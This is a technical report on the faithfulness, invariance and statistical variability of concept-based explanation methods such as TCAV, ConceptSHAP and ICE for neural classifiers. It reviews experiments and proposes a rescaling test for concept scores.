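In the guarantees for concept autoencoders, the scores divide the output of F_A, a surrogate for the network F. In the extreme case where the decoder returns the same activations for every input, F_A is constant and all concepts score zero under insertion, occlusion and the Shapley value. These scores add up exactly to the change in F_A and satisfy symmetry, dummy and linearity, but they give no information about F (own derivation). This problem is visible only in the fidelity error.

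In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja presented evidence that this happens in practice. They argue that a surrogate should be about as simple as the calculation a reader performs when looking at the explanation, and should use the importance scores the reader sees. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness, multiplies each concept value by its importance, adds the products for each class, and compares the results with the network's actual outputs. One metric is the average error in the class scores. The other, which this report calls the probability error, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, so 0 means agreement and 1 means no overlap.

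As a sanity check, they built explanations of known quality for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. The perfect explanation used the final layer's weight vectors as concepts and their lengths as importances. They then randomised the importances, and then the concepts as well. Under a sound measure, each version should score as less faithful than the one before. The table shows the probability errors for their own surrogate and those of ICE and ConceptSHAP, averaged over ten random seeds.

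| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's evaluation | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE's evaluation | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| Surrogate Faithfulness | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Under ConceptSHAP's evaluation, random concepts looked far more faithful than perfect ones. Agreement with the network's predicted class was 9.0 per cent with perfect concepts and 97.6 per cent with random ones. These results used the original training objective for the translation network, which has about a million parameters in this test. With a different objective, the three explanations scored almost the same. Randomising the importances changes neither ConceptSHAP's evaluation results nor ICE's, because neither surrogate uses them. A high completeness score is therefore no evidence that the individual ConceptSHAP scores are right,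 and the efficiency axiom constrains only their sum.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven concept discovery methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class. Sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation with a few active concepts, had the lowest probability error, 0.195. ICE's error was 0.628, and ConceptSHAP's was 0.882, about the same as that of the fully random explanation. ICE's surrogate matched the network's top class 98.9 per cent of the time, so a test of the top class alone would have missed the errors in the other classes.

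ICE's result is consistent with the proof that its contributions add up, because the proof concerns their sum to the rebuilt class score. ICE learns each class's concepts only from pictures of that class, and Kumar and Ahuja explain that these concepts reconstruct pictures of other classes badly. In the terms of Kůr and colleagues, the additivity error is zero and the fidelity error is large. Measuring the fidelity error only on zebra pictures would not show how badly the zebra concepts reproduce the zebra score of a horse picture.

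Some methods reduce the reconstruction error by adding a residual that contains what the named concepts leave out. Kumar and Ahuja note that ICE and two other methods achieve completeness this way, but that they cannot show the residual in the user's explanation because it has no interpretation. For example, if two named concepts score 3 and 1 and the residual scores 3, the scores add up to an output of 7, but the named concepts explain only 4 of it (own calculation).

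The comparison is somewhat unfair to ConceptSHAP. Its scores are shares of accuracy, and their definition does not imply that multiplying them by concept values reproduces a class score. With the best possible translation, η can't fall when a concept is added to a group, so the shares are never negative, whereas a class score often needs negative weights (own derivation). The poor result shows that the scores are unsuitable as weights, but it does not refute the Shapley axioms for η. The perfect explanation also suits Surrogate Faithfulness by construction, because both are weighted sums of the same form as the network's final layer.

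Kumar and Ahuja also criticise evaluations that delete concepts and measure how much the output changes. Setting a concept to zero may fail to remove it or may disturb other concepts, and the altered activations may be unlike those of any real picture. The same concern applies to the insertion and occlusion scores, since both depend on the output for combinations such as "stripes and nothing else". A method can satisfy attribution completeness and still have this problem, since the Shapley value always satisfies it but uses such combinations.

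Kumar and Ahuja test only the final layer, leaving earlier layers to future work because the outputs there depend non-linearly on the concepts. Kůr and colleagues prove bounds for earlier layers too, but they tested them at only two places, and the rest of the network was affine at both. Neither set of experiments measures how far the sum of the concept scores is from the output when the rest of the network is non-linear.

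## Experiments that hold the network's function fixed

The proofs show that some changes to a network can alter a concept score without altering the network's outputs, but not how large the effect is in practice. It may be small if training leaves a layer's units with similar scales, and it may be hard to distinguish from the uncertainty in a CAV fitted to a few dozen photographs. An experimenter can measure the effect by changing a trained network without changing its function, then recomputing the scores.

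### The input-shift test

The test mentioned earlier, in which the experimenter shifts every input and corrects the first layer's biases, comes from Kindermans and colleagues, who published it in 2017 for heat maps. For a shift of c, the correction to a unit with incoming weights w is to subtract w · c from its bias b:

w · (x + c) + (b − w · c) = w · x + b.

Shifting a network's input can change its integrated gradients score even when the network is adjusted to keep the output the same, as an example with one input shows (own calculation). Let F(x) = 2x and x = 3. The gradient is 2, and integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives a score of 6. After a shift of 10, the input is 13 and the adjusted network computes 2x − 20. The gradient is still 2, but integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 now gives 26. Moving the baseline to 10 along with the input restores the score of 6.

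TCAV passes this test automatically, as long as the experimenter shifts the concept photographs too, because all hidden activations stay the same (own derivation). A useful test for concept methods has to change the layer that the method uses. Shifting a linear layer's activations and correcting the next layer's bias does this, but it is a milder test than rescaling units. The shift changes neither the mean difference nor the normal of any classifier with an unpenalized intercept. It does change Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity with a baseline of zero, for the same reason it changes integrated gradients.

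### A protocol for concept scores

The steps below adapt the idea to a hidden layer (own proposal).

1. *Change the network.* Rescale the units of a ReLU layer by positive factors and let the next layer compensate. The factors should be of realistic size, for example no larger than the ratios between the standard deviations of the layer's own units. A residual network, in which successive blocks add their outputs to a running sum, needs more care. Every block that writes to a unit of the sum must use the same factor, and every block that reads it must compensate.
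2. *Confirm that the outputs agree.* Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent of a floating-point number, so with such factors the outputs should match to the last digit. Other factors leave small rounding errors. The check should include random noise images, since ordinary photographs may never activate a unit that contains a mistake.
3. *Refit the CAVs* on the same concept and comparison examples, with the same random seed and the same penalty.
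4. *Compare the results.* Record how many concept sensitivities change sign, how far each TCAV score moves, whether the significance test reaches the same verdict, and whether the concepts keep their order of importance.
5. *Repeat with fresh comparison examples*, using each new draw for both networks.

Two controls can reveal errors in the code. Permuting the units should not change the scores for any of the methods examined earlier, and rescaling them should not change any sign obtained with a mean-difference CAV.

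Step 3 keeps the penalty fixed because most users never adjust it. Rerunning the test with a penalty chosen by cross-validation in each network would show how much of the change comes from the penalty.

### How much a score moves when nothing changes

Even on one unchanged network, a TCAV score depends on which comparison photographs the user draws. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measure the resulting variability of a CAV by adding up the variances of its entries over repeated draws. For logistic regression with a penalty, they prove that this sum falls in proportion to 1/N as the number N of comparison examples grows and the concept examples stay fixed. The proof assumes that the CAV converges to a limit and that the comparison activations surround the average concept activation. They derive similar results for support vector machines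 and the mean difference.

They varied N from 10 to 300. For each value they computed 50 CAVs from separate draws, and they repeated the whole procedure ten times. They tested image classifiers, a small network for predicting income, language models, and models that combine images with text. For each setting they fitted a curve of the form a/N + b. The table shows this report's own calculations from their fitted curves for the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" at an early block of ResNet-50.

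| CAV | CAV variability, N = 50 | CAV variability, N = 300 | Standard deviation of TCAV score, N = 50 | Standard deviation of TCAV score, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.254 | 0.126 | 0.046 | 0.038 |
| Support vector machine | 0.548 | 0.498 | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| Mean difference | 0.155 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.022 |

A pure 1/N law would reduce the variability sixfold between the two columns. The reduction for the mean difference is fairly close to that, at about four and a half times, but the variability only halves for logistic regression and barely falls for the support vector machine. At N = 300, the constant b makes up about 80 per cent of the fitted variability for logistic regression and 98 per cent for the support vector machine. The 1/N law describes what happens for very large N, so it isn't reliable for a classifier when users have only a few hundred comparison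 photographs.

The TCAV score may remain noisy even when the CAV settles. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs, whose concept sensitivity is close to zero. TCAV counts only signs, so a tiny movement of the CAV can change such an input's contribution from 0 to 1. If the sensitivity in the limit is exactly zero, the sign stays random however many examples the user adds. If it is small but nonzero, the noise eventually disappears, but this may take far more examples than anyone collects (own derivation).

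The problem was much worse on the income network. At its first hidden layer, the fitted curves for the support vector machine imply a standard deviation of 0.24 for the concept "female" and 0.32 for "male" at N = 300, out of a maximum of 0.5. The corresponding figure for the mean difference is 0.08 (own calculations).

Averaging over s independent runs divides the variance of the TCAV score by s. For logistic regression in the table, averaging 30 runs with N = 50 would reduce the standard deviation from 0.046 to about 0.008 (own calculation). Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs of modest size for stable TCAV scores, and a single run with as many examples as possible for a stable CAV.

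Repeated runs do not remove the error from the choice of concept photographs, because all runs normally share them. For a mean-difference CAV, the covariance of the estimate is Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of comparison and concept examples and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of their activations. With 500 comparison photographs, 50 concept photographs and equal covariances, the concept photographs account for 91 per cent of the variance (own calculation). Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the size of the concept set and found that larger sets stabilised the CAV, but the TCAV score was again less predictable.

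### Replacing the sign count with a smooth score

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose to fix the instability at its source by replacing each input's contribution of 0 or 1 with Φ(αS). Here S is the input's concept sensitivity and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An input with a sensitivity near zero then contributes about ½. The parameter α controls the steepness, and a very large α brings back ordinary TCAV.

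To choose α, they model the sensitivity of one input as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N, whose randomness comes from the CAV. The setting α† = √N/σ turns the score into the probability that μ is positive, given the estimate and no prior knowledge. A lower setting, α* = √N/(σ√(s − 1)), needs only one CAV, fitted to all the examples, and gives the same average score as splitting the examples into s batches, fitting a CAV to each and averaging the TCAV scores.

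For a neutral concept (μ = 0) with s = 5, this model gives the following variances (own calculations from their formulas).

| Score | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Average over five batches | 0.050 | 0.22 |
| Smooth score with α* | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| Smooth score with α† | 0.083 | 0.29 |

The smooth score with α* thus has about a third less variance than the average over batches. None of these variances depends on N, so more examples do not reduce the variance for a neutral concept unless the user also increases the number of batches s or keeps α fixed while N grows.

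Splitting the examples into batches makes each CAV noisier, which moves the average score towards 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau do not stress this effect. If the mean sensitivity is twice its standard error with all examples together, ordinary TCAV averages 0.98, but ten batches average 0.74 (own calculation). The α* setting reproduces this bias by design. Any comparison between two networks should therefore use the same number of batches and the same batch size for both.

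Schnoor and colleagues tested the scores on bird photographs covering ten species and ten attributes, using a fixed ResNet-18 with a non-linear classifier on top. They drew 250 CAVs per setting with 40, 160 or 400 examples each. The α* score had the lowest variance and ordinary TCAV the highest, while the order of the concepts hardly changed. The variance of the class scores fell with N for every method, though generally more slowly than 1/N. Smoothing doesn't correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction, and they found the result could depend heavily on how they built the reference CAV, because some attributes are more common in certain species.

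For whole classes, the method divides each input's sensitivity by its own standard error, and this has an unintended benefit for invariance (own derivation). Let m be the mean-difference CAV, C the covariance of its estimate and ∇h the gradient. The standardised sensitivity is

t = ∇h · m / √(∇hᵀC∇h).

Under a linear change of coordinates A, the numerator stays the same, as shown earlier, and so does the denominator, because C becomes ACAᵀ. So t keeps both its size and its sign, whereas the sensitivity along a CAV of length one keeps only its sign. Whitening also achieves this, but it requires the inverse of a covariance matrix, which cannot be estimated from a few dozen photographs. For t, the user needs only the variance of ∇h · a across the activations a of the concept and comparison examples.

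With a discriminant CAV, smoothing can make the problem worse. In the earlier example, rescaling one unit by 10 changed the sensitivity from 0.5 to −0.49. With 50 concept and 50 comparison examples, the standardised sensitivity changes from 2.2 to −4.9, so the α† score falls from 0.99 to almost 0 (own calculation). The score indicates near certainty about the sign, even though the sign depends on how the activations are scaled, because it accounts only for sampling error.

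### Comparing the change with the noise

Showing that a method violates implementation invariance doesn't require a statistical test. If the method uses the same examples and random seeds for two functionally equivalent networks, and a score differs between them by more than rounding error, it has explained them differently. Noise from the choice of examples and seeds matters for judging whether a user would notice the difference.

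Let Tᵣ be the original network's score for draw r, and T′ᵣ the changed network's score for the same draw. The average of (T′ᵣ − Tᵣ)² measures the effect of the change. For two independent draws on the unchanged network, the expected squared difference is 2σ², where σ² is now the variance of Tᵣ. If the average is well below 2σ², changing the network affects the score less than choosing new comparison photographs does (own proposal).

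The two-unit layer from the earlier rescaling example, with gradient (1, −0.5) and mean difference (1, 1), illustrates this. Suppose the user draws 50 examples of each kind, and the classifier is Fisher's discriminant with a known covariance. All inputs share one gradient, so each draw gives a TCAV score of 0 or 1, and the average squared difference between two scores is the share of draws on which they disagree. Two independent draws on the original network disagree 2.5 per cent of the time. The table shows the effect of multiplying the first unit by a given factor while the next layer compensates (own calculations).

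| Factor | Average TCAV score, discriminant CAV | Disagreement with original network on the same draw | Average TCAV score, mean-difference CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.987 | 0% | 0.987 |
| 1.2 | 0.872 | 11.5% | 0.987 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 97.5% | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 98.7% | 0.987 |

Even a factor of 1.2 produces more than four times as much disagreement as the noise does. The example uses a gradient chosen to be vulnerable, so these figures don't indicate how often real concepts would fail. That depends on the angles between gradients and CAVs in trained networks and on how much those networks' units differ in scale.

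The average score matters as well as the individual differences. Pairing the draws removes most of the sampling noise, so an experimenter with enough draws may detect a shift of 0.01 that no user would care about. A significance test that compares the scores with those of random CAVs may give the same result in both networks even though the scores differ considerably. Reporting the shift, the noise and the test result together avoids both problems.

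Searches up to October 2026, combining "implementation invariance" with TCAV, concept vectors and equivalent or reparameterised networks, found no published study that runs such a test on a concept method. The closest is an additional experiment by Wenkmann and Garreau on the income network. Before fitting the CAV, they either left the activations alone, divided each unit by its largest absolute value, or gave each unit mean 0 and variance 1. This rescaling resembles the proposed test, but they compared the variability of the results under each option and did not report whether the scores or their signs differed. CAV variability fell with N in every case, and dividing by the largest absolute value produced the most variable sensitivities. That last difference may be partly due to scale, since multiplying a CAV by 10 multiplies its variance by 100.

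### Layers as different splits of one function

The test can be run on a single network by comparing its layers, since each layer splits the same function at a different point. Users already compute TCAV scores at several layers. The experimenter does not have to alter any weights, but can't control how the layers differ.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked when CAVs at two layers can have the same effect. Let f be the part of the network between the layers, so that it turns the earlier activations a into the later ones. They call the vectors v₁ and v₂ consistent if

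f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every input.

Moving the earlier activations by v₁ then has the same result as moving the later ones by v₂. They prove that, for a smooth f, this is possible only if f is the sum of a linear function, a constant and a periodic function with period v₁. A trained network is unlikely to contain a function that repeats along a CAV.

A single ReLU layer can prevent consistency (own calculation). If f applies a ReLU to each of two units and v₁ = (1, 1), then adding v₁ to the activations (2, −1) changes the later layer by (1, 0), while adding it to (−1, 2) changes the later layer by (0, 1). No single v₂ can match both changes.

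This kind of consistency concerns steps of a fixed size, whereas TCAV uses derivatives, and the two can disagree (own derivation). For example, f(a) = a + sin(2πa) has the permitted form for v₁ = v₂ = 1. If the class score equals the later activation, the concept sensitivity is always 1 at the later layer, but at the earlier layer it is 1 + 2π cos(2πa), which is about −5.3 at a = 0.5. Consistent vectors therefore do not guarantee equal TCAV scores. If f is affine, the two notions agree, and the mean difference gives consistent vectors because v₂ is then the linear part of f applied to v₁.

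Nicolson and colleagues measured how far real CAVs are from consistency, using the concept "striped" in two layers near the end of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They defined the error as the length of f(a + v₁) − (a₂ + v₂), where a₂ = f(a), and scaled down the vectors to keep the activations realistic. The error was lower for striped CAVs than for CAVs fitted to random pictures, so the two layers share some information about stripes. Optimising v₂ directly lowered the error further, but not to zero.

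The search could choose any v₂, so it would have found the right vector in any linear coordinate system (own derivation). The later layer's coordinates therefore cannot explain the optimised vector's remaining error. That error remains because the same step v₁ affects the later layer differently for different inputs. The gap between the fitted CAV and the optimised vector, however, may depend on the classifier and its coordinates.

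### How often TCAV scores disagree across layers

Nicolson and colleagues then compared TCAV scores across layers, using ImageNet and *Elements*, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes in which they controlled what defined each class. For the class of solid red squares, TCAV gave "cross" a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although classifiers detected shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer. On ImageNet, TCAV scores at a late layer of the ResNet-50 indicated that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while scores at earlier layers showed no such sensitivity. Classifiers detected stripes with over 96 per cent accuracy at every layer.

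They summarise this with a consistency score, |2(p − 0.5)|, where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score exceeds the average for random CAVs. The consistency score is 1 if all layers lie on the same side of that average and 0 if they split evenly.

| | *Elements* | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Concept–class pairs with a score of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
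| Concept–class pairs with a score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

The ImageNet figures cover 6 classes and 16 concepts. If five layers each scored above or below the average for random CAVs independently and with equal probability, the consistency measure would average 0.375 (own calculation). Agreement is therefore far better than chance, but a user who tests one layer has a fair risk of choosing a class-concept pair on which the layers disagree. The measure also doesn't reflect how far each score is from the random average. If that average is 0.5, layers with TCAV scores of 0.55 and 0.95 count as fully consistent.

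In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) use an agreement score that does reflect distance, defined as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the TCAV scores of two layers. They compared earlier layers with the penultimate layer because the class score is an affine function of that layer's activations, which makes its TCAV score quick to compute. If the layers agreed, users could compute the TCAV score only at the penultimate layer.

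The test covered three image classifiers, Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on four datasets: CelebA (faces), ISIC (skin lesions), SCDB (synthetic shapes) and ImageNet. The penultimate layer was the average pooling layer, which averages each feature's values over the image. The table shows the mean agreement scores across the twelve combinations of network and dataset (own calculations from the paper's figures).

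| Layer, counting back from pooling | Mean-difference CAV, average | Mean-difference CAV, lowest | Support vector machine, average | Support vector machine, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.200 | 0.77 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.548 | 0.77 | 0.605 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.631 | 0.81 | 0.619 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.237 | 0.72 | 0.467 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.244 | 0.73 | 0.306 |

Aslam and colleagues describe agreement as mostly above 0.75 up to four layers back. With the mean difference, 45 of the 60 values across all five layers exceed this threshold, compared with 35 of 60 for the support vector machine (own count). The exceptions are serious, such as the value of 0.244 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which means that the scores differ by 0.756 on average and often point in opposite directions. By comparison, a layer with a neutral score of 0.5 for every concept would have an agreement of 0.5 with a penultimate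 layer whose scores are all 0 or 1. The ImageNet test used only the concept "stripes" with a few animal classes, though, so one or two classes could have a large effect.

On RoBERTa, a language model trained to detect toxic comments, agreement was perfect at all five layers with the mean difference and between 0.440 and 0.697 with the support vector machine. The mean difference also varied less between runs in most settings. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, for example, the average standard deviation over 30 CAVs was 0.047, compared with 0.134 for the support vector machine. Part of this stability may come from scores stuck at 0 or 1, which cannot vary unless the sensitivities of many inputs change sign.

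The lowest value in the first row comes from DenseNet-121 on CelebA. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, so one layer's output alone doesn't determine the rest of the computation. If the CAVs used only that output, the comparison was not between two complete splits of the function, so layer invariance would not apply to it (own inference).

### What pooling reveals

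The other two networks come close to providing the missing experiment. In the standard ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, only average pooling and one linear layer follow the last convolutional block. The map from that block to the pooling layer is therefore linear, with no ReLU in between. By the earlier algebra, the mean-difference CAV should give identical sensitivities at both layers if it is computed from the same examples. The algebra does not guarantee this for a support vector machine. The agreement scores that Aslam and colleagues report for these two layers closely match the prediction.

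| Network and CAV | CelebA | ISIC | SCDB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, mean difference | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-50, support vector machine | 0.913 | 0.762 | 0.833 | 0.950 |
| Inception-v3, mean difference | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| Inception-v3, support vector machine | 0.420 | 0.708 | 0.742 | 0.942 |

The small shortfalls on SCDB should not occur if both layers use the same examples. Drawing examples at random separately for each layer would explain them, but this is an inference.

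In one test, they trained Inception-v3 to tell blonde hair from other hair and tested the concept "necktie" for the non-blonde class. With the support vector machine, the average TCAV score over 30 CAVs was 1.000 at the pooling layer and 0.533 just before it, with a standard deviation of 0.507. Since the class score is linear in the activations at both layers, each CAV can only give a score of 0 or 1, so 16 CAVs gave 1 and 14 gave 0 at the earlier layer. The standard error of that average is 0.093, and the gap between the layers is about five times as large (own calculations). With the mean difference, the average score was 1.000 at both layers.

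Pooling removes information about where in the image a feature occurs, and the support vector machine may use this information to find neckties. But the class score depends on the activations only through their averages, so the network doesn't use position after this point. For this pair of layers, the disagreement comes from the classifier relying on information that the rest of the network ignores, as it did with the added unit that had no outgoing effect, and not from a difference in how the network uses the concept (own derivation).

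### Coordinates or content

Most pairs of layers have ReLUs between them, and such layers may disagree for at least two reasons. They may express the same information in different coordinates, or they may hold different information. For example, an early layer may respond to any alternation of light and dark, while a later one responds to striped fur. Nicolson and colleagues favour the second explanation and speculate that CAVs at different layers represent different components of a concept. This is possible even when detection accuracy is high at every layer, because classifiers at different layers could separate the same photographs by different cues.

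The choice of CAV can help distinguish the two explanations (own derivation). TCAV scores from a mean-difference CAV do not depend on a layer's linear coordinates. The low agreement of the mean difference for ResNet-50 on ImageNet must therefore come from the non-linear steps between the layers, or from a change in what striped photographs have in common on average at each layer, rather than from differently scaled or mixed units. With a support vector machine, or with Concept Gradient at a hidden layer, either explanation is possible.

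Running the rescaling test at each layer would settle more of these cases. For example, the score for stripes might be 0.9 at one layer and 0.3 at the next. If realistic rescaling of the first layer can move its score anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9, the gap is not evidence that the two layers treat stripes differently. If rescaling moves the score by no more than 0.05, the choice of scale at that layer cannot explain the gap.

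## Experiments on models whose use of a concept is known

When TCAV scores at two layers disagree, comparing them does not show which is right. To find out, researchers need a network whose use of the concept they already know. They build a dataset in which the concept either determines the label or is unrelated to it, train a network on it, and check whether the scores match the network's known use of the concept.

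### Sensitivity for concepts

The sensitivity axioms concern input features, which one can change one at a time. A concept such as colour is spread over many pixels, but in a synthetic picture the experimenter can still change it alone. Let x_red and x_green be two versions of a picture that differ only in the colour of one object. The axioms then become:

- *Sensitivity (a):* if F(x_red) ≠ F(x_green), colour gets a score that differs from neutral.
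- *Sensitivity (b):* if F(x_red) = F(x_green) for every picture, colour gets a neutral score.

A neutral concept has a signed score of 0 but usually a TCAV score of about 0.5, because a direction unrelated to the class should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it. However, TCAV counts only positive sensitivities, so the score is 0 if every sensitivity is exactly zero (own derivation), the same as for a concept that always lowers the class score.

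If the label depends only on shape, and colour is independent of the label, a network gains nothing from using colour. But both axioms are about the network's function, and the training data only make it likely that this function ignores colour. To check, the experimenter still has to recolour pictures and measure how much the output changes.

### Colour in a network that classifies orientation

Schrouff and colleagues ran such a test in 2021. Their bars dataset contains noisy black pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a vertical or horizontal bar that is red or green. They trained a network with three ReLU layers to recognise the bar's orientation, which is independent of its colour. The network's accuracy was 99.97 per cent on the training set and 100 per cent on the test set. Recolouring the bars changed the predicted probability by only 0.0011 on average.

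The TCAV results for colour were nonetheless significant in two of the three layers. The red-to-green direction appeared to favour the class in the first two layers and to count against it in the third. The colour sensitivities were smaller than those for orientation, but the TCAV score does not reflect their size.

A linear classifier separated red from green perfectly at every layer of this network. Colour is easy to preserve by accident, since the total red minus the total green is a weighted sum of pixels, and even an untrained layer may pass it on (own inference). Orientation is not preserved as easily. In a second network, trained to recognise colour, classifiers for orientation did little better than chance (50 per cent), with an area under the ROC curve of 59 per cent at the first layer and 51 per cent at the third.

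A concept that a layer encodes but the network ignores can get an extreme TCAV score, as an example constructed for this report shows. Suppose one unit holds orientation, another holds colour, and the class score equals the first unit. The ideal colour CAV is (0, 1), which gives a sensitivity of zero. A CAV fitted to a finite sample will be slightly off, say (0.02, 1.00), about one degree away. Every picture then has a sensitivity of 0.02, so the TCAV score is 1. Another sample may tilt the CAV the other way and produce a score of 0. Schrouff and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments when scores for irrelevant concepts flipped between 0 and 1 as they resampled the pictures.

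Checking whether a classifier can detect the concept would exclude orientation from the analysis of the colour network, where orientation CAVs are little better than random directions, but it would not exclude colour from the analysis of the orientation network.

Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS) multiplies the average sensitivity along a path by the distance moved in the concept's direction. It handles the invented case better. Between a baseline of (0, 0) and a picture at (1, 1), it gives the tilted CAV a score of 0.02 out of a total rise of 1 (own calculation). On the bars, ICS gave colour scores close to 0 and orientation scores of about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones.

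### The model contrast score

To compare the two methods, Schrouff and colleagues used a measure that Yang and Kim proposed in 2019. It takes one network F₁ that has the concept C among its classes and another network F₂ for which C is irrelevant. If T(k, C; F) is the score of concept C for class k in network F, the model contrast score is

MCS = T(C, C; F₁) − max over k of T(k, C; F₂).

The result includes only pictures that the networks classify correctly, so that their errors do not affect it. The first term tests sensitivity (a) and the second tests sensitivity (b). For TCAV the ideal value is 0.5, since the relevant concept should score 1 and the irrelevant one 0.5. For ICS, a larger value is better.

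The neutral baseline is an activation at which the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. The median contrast for each method on the bars was as follows.

| Concept | Layer | TCAV | ICS, black image as baseline | ICS, neutral baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | First | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Orientation | Second | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Orientation | Third | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
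| Colour | First | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Colour | Second | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Colour | Third | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

None of the TCAV medians is near 0.5. A contrast of 0 means TCAV could not distinguish the network that needs the concept from the one that doesn't. In five of the six rows, TCAV's 95 per cent interval ran from 0 to 1, so the result depended almost entirely on the sample. The ICS intervals were far narrower and never included 0.

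The second dataset, BAM, has more realistic pictures. Each shows one of ten kinds of object, such as a dog or a backpack, pasted onto one of ten kinds of scene, such as a bedroom. The combinations are balanced across the 90,000 training pictures, so objects do not predict scenes. Schrouff and colleagues fine-tuned one set of networks to recognise the objects and another to recognise the scenes. The table shows averages, calculated for this report, of their median contrasts for three objects and three scenes in ResNet-50. The concept-forgetting baseline moves the activation 100 units in the direction opposite to the CAV.

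| Layer | TCAV | ICS, concept-forgetting | ICS, black image | ICS, neutral baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third convolutional stack | 0.27 | 0.09 | – | – |
| Fourth convolutional stack | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fifth convolutional stack | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Final layer, before the softmax | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

ICS separates the networks well at the final layer with the concept-forgetting baseline, but with the neutral baseline the contrast there is only 0.05. At earlier layers the contrast often disappears. Schrouff and colleagues report that relevant concepts also got small values at these layers, which is a practical failure of sensitivity (a). They suspect the cause is the large number of units in some layers, which leaves a CAV's direction poorly determined when it is fitted to few pictures. On the bars, reducing the number of pictures per unit from 30 to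 0.1 cut the contrast from 45 to 15 per cent.

The measure also penalises TCAV somewhat too heavily because it takes the maximum over classes. If the irrelevant concept's score for each of ten classes were independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the highest score would be 1 in 99.9 per cent of cases. The contrast would then be 0, even though the scores average 0.5, the correct value (own calculation).

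### Concepts that occur together

In both of these datasets the irrelevant concept is independent of the label. Real concepts are often correlated, and a CAV for one may then partly represent another. Nicolson and colleagues call such concepts entangled and studied them with their *Elements* dataset. They trained a network on each of three versions:

- In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture are equally likely.
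- In the second, triangles are the only red shapes, but triangles can have other colours.
- In the third, red and triangle occur only together.

They then measured the cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle". The two CAVs had no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, often had a negative cosine similarity, so the red CAV also stood for "not blue" and "not green".

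The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the second, "red" did too. Suppose the class score depends only on a triangle unit and increases with it, and the CAV for "red" is (1, 0.5), where the first coordinate is redness and the second is triangularity. Then the sensitivity to "red" is positive for every picture (own calculation).

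Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the second network probably doesn't use redness, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, out of 5,000 pictures in total. This result rules out a network that requires redness, since such a network would miss the blue triangles. But in the second version every red shape is a triangle, so a network could use redness as extra evidence for a triangle without missing any (own derivation). A picture of a red striped square would be the decisive test. If the network classifies it as a striped triangle, the high score for "red" was right.

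### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

In *ICON decomposition*, a preprint from August 2026, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues attribute such false positives to scoring each concept on its own. They instead score all concepts jointly, together with the outcome the network was trained to predict. They first use partial least squares, a statistical technique for data with many correlated variables, to find directions in the activation space that vary together with weighted mixtures of the concept labels. They then divide the variance along each direction among the labels, starting with the one with the largest weight. Each later label gets only the variance that the earlier ones leave unexplained. A concept's score is its share of the layer's variance, and the shares and the unexplained remainder add up to 1.

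The first experiment used ToyBrains, a simulator that draws 64-by-64-pixel pictures from a known causal graph. Of 100 concepts, 15 influence the picture. The other 85 affect no pixels, though 60 of them are correlated with one of the 15. No network can respond to those 85, so their true importance is exactly zero, which is a stronger guarantee than the bars provide. Rane and colleagues trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 pictures and 30 concepts. They scaled the estimated and true importance to each add up to 1, then measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between them.

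| Layer | ICON's error | Best competing method's error |
|---|---|---|
| Second-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

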